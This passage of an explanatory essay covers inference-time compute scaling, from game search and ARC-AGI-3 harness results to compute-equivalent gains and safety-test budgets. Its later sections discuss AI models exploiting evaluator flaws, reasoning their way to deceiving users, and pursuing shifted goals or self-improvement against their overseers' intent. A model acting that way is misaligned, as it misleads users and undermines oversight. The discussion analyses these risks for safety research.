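Another reason comes from training. If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, they all earn the same reward and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time produces at least one right answer in 15% of groups of 16. At a success rate of 0.01%, this falls to 0.16% of groups, so training rarely has a right answer to reinforce.

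Results from games are more mixed. The weakest policies gained the most from search in Darkforest's tests and in small poker games, but not in chess endgames. However, game programs can rely on the rules for legal moves and final results, while a language model that reasons in text has to supply the possible steps and judge them itself.

Chaubard argues that a model trained only on bubble sort, a slow way to sort a list, would never arrive at merge sort, a much faster method, no matter how long it thought. Brown agrees that it probably would not. But if a model trained on varied data has even a small chance of coming up with merge sort, a quick test would show that merge sort is faster. As in the formula for n samples, that chance, p, must be large enough for the available budget.

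### One model at several budgets

In the same conversation, Brown says a single score per model no longer makes sense and researchers should plot results against inference compute or cost. He credits the ARC Prize Foundation with doing this early. Its benchmark ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of small puzzle games in which a player sees a grid of coloured squares and has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with a human baseline, and 100% means the model finished every level at least as efficiently as that baseline.

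ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports one model's results at several "reasoning effort" settings. In the standard setup, the model can carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The adapted setup also preserves the model's private reasoning between actions and summarizes long histories. The dollar figures are the total cost of each run.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
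|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

In the standard setup, a higher effort setting raised the same model's score by 24 points. It also cut the total cost by almost half, because the model finished the games in fewer actions and so needed fewer calls. In Go and chess, by contrast, the computation per move rises directly with the amount of search. A higher effort setting therefore doesn't always increase the computation used in a run.

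In the adapted setup, reasoning effort made almost no difference to the score. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% there even with effort set to "none", 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard setup. Where both setups solved the same games at the same effort, the adapted one used 49% fewer tokens. The large gain from the adapted setup thus came without retraining or more computation, mostly because the model no longer had to work out again what it had already learned about a game.

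GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November 2026. Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's figures of 70.3% in the standard setup and 100% in the adapted one. In the standard setup, it beat GPT-6 Astra's best score by about 8 points, and switching to the adapted setup added about 30 more. ARC Prize's *Results* lists only the 100% score, next to scores for other companies' models, so readers can't tell from the list alone which differences are due to the models and which to the setups.

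### The same weights in three setups

OpenAI had noticed the problem in July 2026 with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. That model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points and lines, but scored only 7.8% on the games that ARC Prize keeps partly private. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Each action took a long time because the model had to interpret the game again.

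Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, went further that month with a system called Schema. It has the model write down each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and plan inside it. These are the results for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games:

| Setup | Score |
|---|---|
| Standard | 13.3% |
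| Reasoning kept and old history summarized | 38.3% |
| Schema | 95.35% |

The second setup also used about a sixth as many output tokens as the first. Schema comes closest to the searches in Go and chess, because the model can try out moves in a program before making them. AlphaGo's developers gave it the rules, but here the model has to discover them, and its program may be wrong until the game behaves differently from what the program predicted.

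Schema's score is somewhat inflated, because Zeng and colleagues used more reasoning effort to rerun every game that scored below 80 and kept the better score. The gap between 13.3% and 95.35% is so large that the reruns alone probably don't explain it. Developers can also study the public games while they design a system, so the score on unfamiliar games might be lower.

OpenAI argues that tests should use the settings its customers use. ARC Prize replied, according to The Decoder, that a standard setup without any provider's special settings allows fair comparisons between models. A shared setup helps when comparing different companies' models. But a better setup is more informative about how much fixed weights can do, because a low score in a poor setup shows little about the model's limits.

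Much cheaper systems can also do well. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) used a compressed open model with 176 billion parameters, which ran on a single graphics card for nine hours without internet access. The system's agents tested guesses about each game with short series of actions and saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful programs in files. The best version scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. Frieder didn't train any weights on the test games, but he improved some versions by training their weights on earlier runs of the system. He attributes the result to many complementary choices in design, training and inference, so the score doesn't isolate the effect of any one choice.

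### When longer reasoning stops paying

Longer reasoning helps little with some questions, such as Brown's example of a person's date of birth. Without web access, a model that hasn't learned the date can at best improve its guess. Brown contrasts this with GeoGuessr, a game in which players work out where a photograph was taken, because a model can combine clues to find the answer.

Where reasoning does help, the benefit of adding more usually shrinks. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that a model's score typically levels off as its thinking time increases. In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra had almost no room left to improve, and it scored 1.3 points lower at maximum effort than at high effort. That difference is too small to show that the extra reasoning did harm. By contrast, the harm in majority voting and in sampling with a poor verifier can be shown mathematically.

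Even steady improvement can require a very large increase in computation. With fixed weights, AlphaProof improved by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points per doubling of computation. At that rate, another 10 points would take 140 to 320 times as much. MAV would need about four times as many simulations for every further 100 Elo points in chess. Charts of such results often look like a straight line because each step along the computation axis is a tenfold increase, which makes it easy to overlook how fast the computation grows.

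Better models can bring the cost back down. Brown suggests in his Stanford slides that a result costing $1 million today might cost $100 next year, and he told Latent Space that people underestimate how much more models now achieve with the same amount of thinking. Much of that saving would presumably come from new training, just as better Go networks needed fewer simulations to reach superhuman strength. A large inference budget then mainly buys earlier access to capabilities that a later model can provide cheaply.

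The time a model spends reasoning may be harder to reduce than the cost. If a model thinks for three weeks, its developers need at least three weeks to see how well it did, and they often need one result before they can plan the next experiment. Brown calls this the strongest argument that progress will take a long time. The delay is worse when the answer has to be tested in the real world. After a few hours of reasoning, a model might propose a drug to extend human life, but finding out whether the drug works would still take years.

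## What the cases have in common and what they imply for open-ended tasks

In each case below, a program searched or reasoned with the same weights or the same stored strategy throughout.

| Case | What stayed fixed | What the search used | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go, AlphaGo Zero | Network | Rules, learned value estimate | 2,130 Elo points |
| Hex | Saved networks | Rules, learned value estimate | About 15 times the search replaces 10 times the training |
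| Chess endgames, Leela | Network | Rules, learned value estimate | Errors down from 0.23% to 0.0004% |
| Poker, Libratus | Blueprint | Rules to the end of the hand, estimated payoffs | 71 mbb/h against one program |
| Poker, turn hold'em | Crudest blueprint | Rules to the end of the hand, estimated payoffs | Exploitability down from 685 to 113 mbb/h |
| Poker, Modicum | Blueprint | Rules, several values per position | 63 mbb/h against the same program Libratus faced |
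| Hanabi, SAD | Policy | Rules, the partner's known policy | Perfect games up from 56% to 71% |
| Diplomacy, SearchBot | Blueprint | Rules, predicted human moves, value estimate | Share of points up from 20% to 51% |
| Stratego, Ataraxos | Policy | Rules, guesses at hidden pieces, value estimate | 123 Elo points |
| Go, KataGo under the ring attack | Network | Rules, learned value estimate | Losses down from 100% to 72% |
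| Proofs, AlphaProof | Network | Lean, estimated steps remaining | Olympiad problems solved up from 33% to 44% |
| Programs, AlphaEvolve | Language models | Scoring function | No test without search |
| Puzzle games, GPT-6 Astra | Language model | Its own reasoning, the game's responses | Score up from 39% to 63% |

These gains can't be added up or ranked, because the units measure different things. An Elo gain depends on how much luck a game involves. If chance decided half of all games, a perfect player would score only 75% against a beginner, which is a gap of 190 Elo points, so no search could add 2,130 in such a game. Winnings against one poker program can't be compared with exploitability, which measures losses to the most damaging opponent possible. The share of problems solved depends on which problems the testers chose.

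The starting points also differ, since AlphaGo Zero's baseline had no search, while AlphaProof's smaller budget already included some. The Libratus and Modicum results come closest to a fair comparison because they were measured in the same unit against the same opponent.

### The argument from games

An argument from these cases to open-ended tasks needs four steps:

1. Search greatly improved fixed policies in games.
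2. It did so because the programs could simulate continuations cheaply, evaluate them reliably, and check a good move more easily than they could find one.
3. Open-ended tasks, such as research or running a business, are similar enough in these respects.
4. Fixed models therefore have a large amount of unused ability at such tasks.

Search improved fixed policies in games, including policies that had not been trained with it. Many of the networks had trained with search, which may have prepared them to benefit from it. But SmartBot, the weakest Hanabi player, follows hand-written rules, and its share of perfect games still doubled when one player searched.

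The reasons for the gains are harder to establish. Most games can be simulated with little compute and scored exactly, so a success doesn't show which of the two mattered. The failures suggest that reliable evaluation matters most. KataGo could simulate the ring attack perfectly, but its value estimate for the ring was wrong, and more search helped only slowly. Ataraxos played worse with search than without it when nothing kept it close to its policy.

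*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reaches a similar result with a simplified mathematical model, in which a program draws several candidate answers and picks the one that a judge scores highest. Drawing more candidates helps more than adding training data if the judge is good and the task is easy enough. The advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

Search can help on tasks where answers can't be checked exactly. Nobody can quickly verify that a Go move is the best one, but search still helps a Go program because it compares moves more accurately than the raw network does. It might help a language model in the same way.

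### How open-ended tasks differ from games

A Go program can compute exactly which position will follow a move, but a model planning a product launch has to predict how customers and competitors will react. Its errors compound over many steps, as they do in a long chain of reasoning.

However, a planner can look a few steps ahead, act, see what happens and plan again, as game programs do at every move, so it doesn't need to predict the whole task. SearchBot looked only two or three rounds ahead in Diplomacy, with imperfect predictions of the other players' moves, and still more than doubled its score. Replanning is less useful when an early mistake can't be undone.

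Mistakes in the model's own work compound too, but a model can repair some of them. An agent that makes a serious error in 2% of its steps has less than a 2% chance of completing 200 steps without a serious error. If it notices and repairs nine out of ten of these errors, its chance of finishing with none unrepaired rises to 67%.

Cybersecurity tests suggest that models have become better at recovering from errors. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that many earlier models stopped improving early because they lost track of their situation and recovered poorly from failures. Since November 2025, it has found models that can make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual number of tokens and that solve some tasks for the first time with those extra tokens.

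Slow feedback, as in drug testing, is a more serious obstacle. *Trading off compute in training and inference*, published in 2023 by the research group Epoch AI, estimates how much training different uses of inference compute can replace. According to the paper, the largest reductions in training compute are possible only when results are easy to check and failed attempts do no harm. Epoch AI's researchers had seen such large reductions only in programming and formal mathematics, and they did not expect many economically important tasks to qualify.

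More thinking can help a scientist choose better experiments and so run fewer of them. But if the number of experiments stays the same and half of a project's time goes to waiting for results, even instant thinking can at most double the project's speed.

Vague goals make evaluation harder, since people may disagree about what a good result is. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) found that reasoning models gained a lot on mathematics but barely improved on a test of creative fiction. On another test of open-ended creative answers, however, several reasoning models beat GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model that was known for good writing and was probably trained with more compute. Only about 10% of the benchmarks examined showed essentially no gain. That share may be higher for real work, because benchmarks tend to use tasks that are easy to score.

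Brown's forecast shows how uncertain such judgements are. In 2017 he was more than 90% confident that no AI would write a thought-provoking novel within ten years. In the conversation published by The Transcript Desk, he says a suitable system built around existing models could probably do it now. He thinks the main remaining difficulty is the length of the task, even though a novel has no exact verifier.

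The argument is therefore strongest for programming, mathematics and computer security, where tests are quick. It is weaker where results arrive slowly or people can't agree on them. The amount of unused ability also depends on how much inference compute people already use. In 2023, Epoch AI expected companies to limit inference compute in widely used products, because they pay for it with every answer. Reasoning models have since increased its use, which leaves less ability unused.

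### Converting gains into training compute

One way to compare gains across tasks is to ask how much more training would have had the same effect. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call this the compute-equivalent gain:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Here C is the training compute of the model that receives an improvement, and C′ is the training compute a model without the improvement would need to reach the same score. In one experiment, a model with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each mathematical word problem, and a fine-tuned copy picked the best. Together they outperformed a model with 175 billion parameters that answered once. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much training compute, so the gain, C′/C, was at least 26.

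Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and calculated the gains from published results.

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Inference compute, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on one set of tests | none | 5–50 |
| Reasoning step by step when asked | over 9 | none | 10 |
| Tree search by a language model agent | over 10 | none | 80 |
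| Choosing among 100 solutions with a trained verifier | over 26 | 0.05% | 200 |
| Learning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20 | 0.1% | 1 |

The first three improvements leave the weights unchanged, while the last two need some new training. Much of the evidence therefore shows only that capabilities can improve without expensive retraining, rather than without any retraining.

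AlphaCode, a DeepMind program for coding contests, is a good example of a gain from sampling alone. With a million samples per problem, a small version beat one that had taken 100 times as much training compute but drew only a thousand samples. The larger version has about 30 times as many parameters, so each of its samples takes roughly 30 times as much compute. The small version therefore made up for having one-hundredth of the training compute by using only about 33 times as much inference compute.

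A large compute-equivalent gain can also mean that extra training compute helps very little. Suppose an improvement adds 20 points to a test score. If ten times the training compute would also add 20 points, the gain is 10. If ten times the compute would add only 5 points, the gain from the same improvement is 10,000. This problem inflates the 100,000-fold figure for poker. By one calculation, fine-tuning and majority voting gave Google's Minerva a gain of 1.2 million on competition mathematics, which Davidson and colleagues consider implausible. Their figure for step-by-step reasoning is probably too high as well, because the large model in the comparison had trained on too little text for its size.

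Epoch AI directly estimated how much inference compute it takes to replace training compute. For most language tasks that don't depend on specific facts, its researchers expected 10 to 100 times as much inference compute to replace about a tenfold increase in training compute. For tasks that involve a series of reasoning steps, they expected 100 to 1,000 times as much to replace about a 100-fold increase. Where answers are easy to check and many attempts are possible, they expected 100,000 to a million times as much to replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase.

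They also repeated and extended Jones's Hex experiments and found that the rate at which search can replace training changes with the player's strength. For weak players, it took about 40 times as much search to replace ten times the training. Close to perfect play, about 13 times as much search could replace 40 times the training, and at perfect play search could no longer replace training.

Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* says that ten times the inference compute is often worth 3 to 10 times the training compute. This range is based on Jones and Epoch AI, so it isn't independent evidence.

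### Measurements since 2023

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that early reasoning models had a compute-equivalent gain of around 10 on three mathematics and science tests. It attributed about half of this to training and half to longer reasoning. The estimates are rough, partly because outsiders have to guess which older model each reasoning model came from.

*Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (Ord, 2025) argues that this division attributes too much of the improvement to training. Even with extended reasoning switched off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote answers about twice as long as its presumed predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did. Ord therefore estimated how the newer model would score at the older one's answer length. He attributed the difference between the two models' scores at that length to training, and the rest of the improvement to longer reasoning.

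| Test | Gain from training (percentage points) | Gain from longer reasoning (percentage points) | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME (mathematics) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The older model might not have gained as much by writing more, because the newer one had been trained to use up to 30 times as many tokens productively. As with AlphaGo Zero's value estimate, training made the weights better suited to additional computation, and that computation then produced most of the improvement.

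Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* raises another objection to Ord's view. If a new model uses ten times as many tokens on a job that would take a person ten times as long, its cost relative to human work hasn't changed. A gain should count as inference scaling only if it requires a higher cost relative to human work. Ord's three tests avoid much of this problem because both models answer the same questions, but the distinction matters for claims about AI progress in general.

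*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares many models' scores with their training compute and the number of tokens they used. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^25 operations needed 111,300 tokens, while those trained with a tenth as many needed 1.6 million. The paper gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but these token counts differ by a factor of only 14. The difference in inference compute is probably even smaller, since models trained with less compute are often smaller and use less compute per token.

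His data also show that, in every release period from 2024 on, scores level off as models use more tokens. Two open models that OpenAI released on the same day show how much the benefit of extra tokens depends on the task. The larger model gained about five times as much per extra token as the smaller one on a scientific programming test, but gained less than the smaller one on a test of customer service tasks.

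Letting a model look things up is another way to improve its performance without retraining. In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) let models retrieve passages from standard training datasets while answering. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, this improved results about as much as using five times the training compute. Training had evidently left much of the information in these datasets unused.

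These measurements can also change how developers train models. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) combines training and repeated sampling in a single compute budget. It recommends smaller models trained on much more text than would be best if each model answered only once. Developers who follow this advice train their models for heavy use of inference compute, so later gains from sampling will partly reflect that training.

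### Whether longer thinking preserves goals

In a game, the rules define winning. AlphaGo Zero plays for the same result whether it runs one simulation or 20,000, so search increases its skill without changing its objective. A language model has no written objective of this kind. Training gives it tendencies that work like goals, and researchers can't yet reliably identify these from its weights.

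Longer thinking doesn't alter those weights, so it is less likely than retraining to change a model's goals. But it can still change the model's behaviour. More search finds more ways to score well with the evaluator, including ways that exploit its mistakes. A model that reasons for longer may also reach conclusions it otherwise wouldn't, such as that deceiving a user would help with a task. An agent that works for weeks also collects notes and memories that influence its later decisions. Brown points out that the only way to be sure how a model will behave after a month of work is to run it for a month.

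Whether an AI can become more capable without changing its goals also affects how it might try to improve itself. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the usual view that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, replies that an AI would have the same reason to worry about a more capable successor that people have. (He uses words like "want" and "fear" as shorthand for how such a system would act.)

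He imagines an AI that people trained to make paper clips, but that learned to value bending metal into the shape of a paper clip. If it trained a better system with the same rewards, the successor might learn to value casting paper clips instead. The successor would make more paper clips, but the original would regard it as a failure and a rival. Something similar happened in a simple experiment in which an AI learned to collect keys and open chests when keys were always scarce. When researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest, although it had been rewarded only for opening chests.

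Salib expects AIs to understand this danger before they can improve themselves, and to learn to improve themselves before they can control a successor's goals. They would then stop at roughly human ability until they could control those goals. He adds that people might push capabilities further, whatever the AIs preferred.

Readers of his draft objected that an AI could improve in ways that need no successor, for example by running on faster processors or learning more about the world. Replying on the AI Alignment Forum as petersalib, he said that an AI which modifies itself, even its hardware, may also end up with different goals. His paper calls faster hardware "relatively limited and low-risk", though he notes that an AI might have to build a chip factory to get it, which people could notice, and that a mind running much faster might develop new priorities. He is also sceptical of exact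 copies, because if the original's goal is to maximize the metal that it bends itself, each copy will want to maximize the metal that it bends and become a competitor.

Longer thinking is most like the faster hardware in this argument, but an AI wouldn't need a factory for it. It might only need permission to use more tokens, or money to rent computers. The Go results show that gains with fixed weights can be large. An AI that refused to train a successor might still become much more capable, and could then work out how to train one safely. That would shorten the pause Salib predicts. However, the levelling off in Ruiloba Portilla's data suggests that language models can't gain indefinitely this way.

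The advantage disappears if the AI trains on the results of its own search, as AlphaGo Zero did. That training changes the weights, and outside a game no rule keeps the goal fixed during training. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the conditions for such a loop of search and training are in place for language models. The cost of reaching a given score on one broad set of tests has fallen by a factor of about 73 a year, which makes it much cheaper to produce long reasoning for training. He can't tell from his data whether any company is running such a loop.

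Stable goals don't make a system safe for people either. If its goals are harmful, longer thinking makes it better at pursuing them.

### Safety tests at small budgets

Brown calls current safety tests "broken" because they usually spend less than $100 on inference, while a government could easily spend $10 million. These tests check whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. If performance rises with computation, a model may pass at the test budget and still be dangerous with a budget 100,000 times larger. In the conversation published by The Transcript Desk, he and Chaubard also discuss why a spending limit on each query would not solve this problem, because a user could combine many queries into a much larger effort.

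Brown wants developers to measure performance at several compute budgets and project it to larger ones. In his 2026 conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, he proposes that companies update their safety frameworks to account for realistic heavy use. *Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) likewise recommends comparing models over the same wide range of budgets. AISI has extended its large-budget tests from cybersecurity to software engineering, mathematics, academic tasks and healthcare, and warns that a single score doesn't show how much computation the testers allowed.

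The projection is the weakest part of the proposal. Suppose a model completes 20% of dangerous tasks with $1 of computation, 30% with $10 and 40% with $100. Extending that trend predicts 90% at $10 million, but the curve could just as well level off at 50%. Small searches in Hex couldn't show where the gains would stop, and tests with small budgets can't show it here either. AISI's cyber results also show that the point where gains stop can move between generations of models, so older models may be a misleading guide.

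A well-funded user could also add more than a large inference budget. Scher argues that inference compute is a small part of drawing out a model's abilities, which also involves better prompts, fine-tuning and software that organizes the model's work. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games rose from 13% to 95% mainly because of a better setup. A projection based on inference compute alone could therefore still be too low.

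Money for inference helps attackers only if they can recognize a good answer. Someone attacking a computer network finds out quickly whether an attempt has worked. Someone with a thousand designs for a pathogen would need a laboratory and a lot of time to find out which, if any, work. Brown's argument is therefore stronger for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. A government could also spend the same $10 million on experts instead of inference.

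Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, in which developers introduce protections before a model reaches the level that testers consider dangerous. Anthropic's 2023 policy, for example, counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and treated the danger threshold as reached once the model passed half the tasks. Developers don't need an exact projection to use a buffer, but they still have to decide how large to make it.

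Rules based on training compute have a similar gap. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10^24 operations. Ord has warned that inference compute might let a model at that limit perform like one trained with 10^27. At the rate Ruiloba Portilla gives for substituting inference compute for training compute, this would take about 16,000 times as much inference compute, and the gains would probably level off first. He concludes that such limits remain useful, but that regulators should allow for some gain from inference when setting them.
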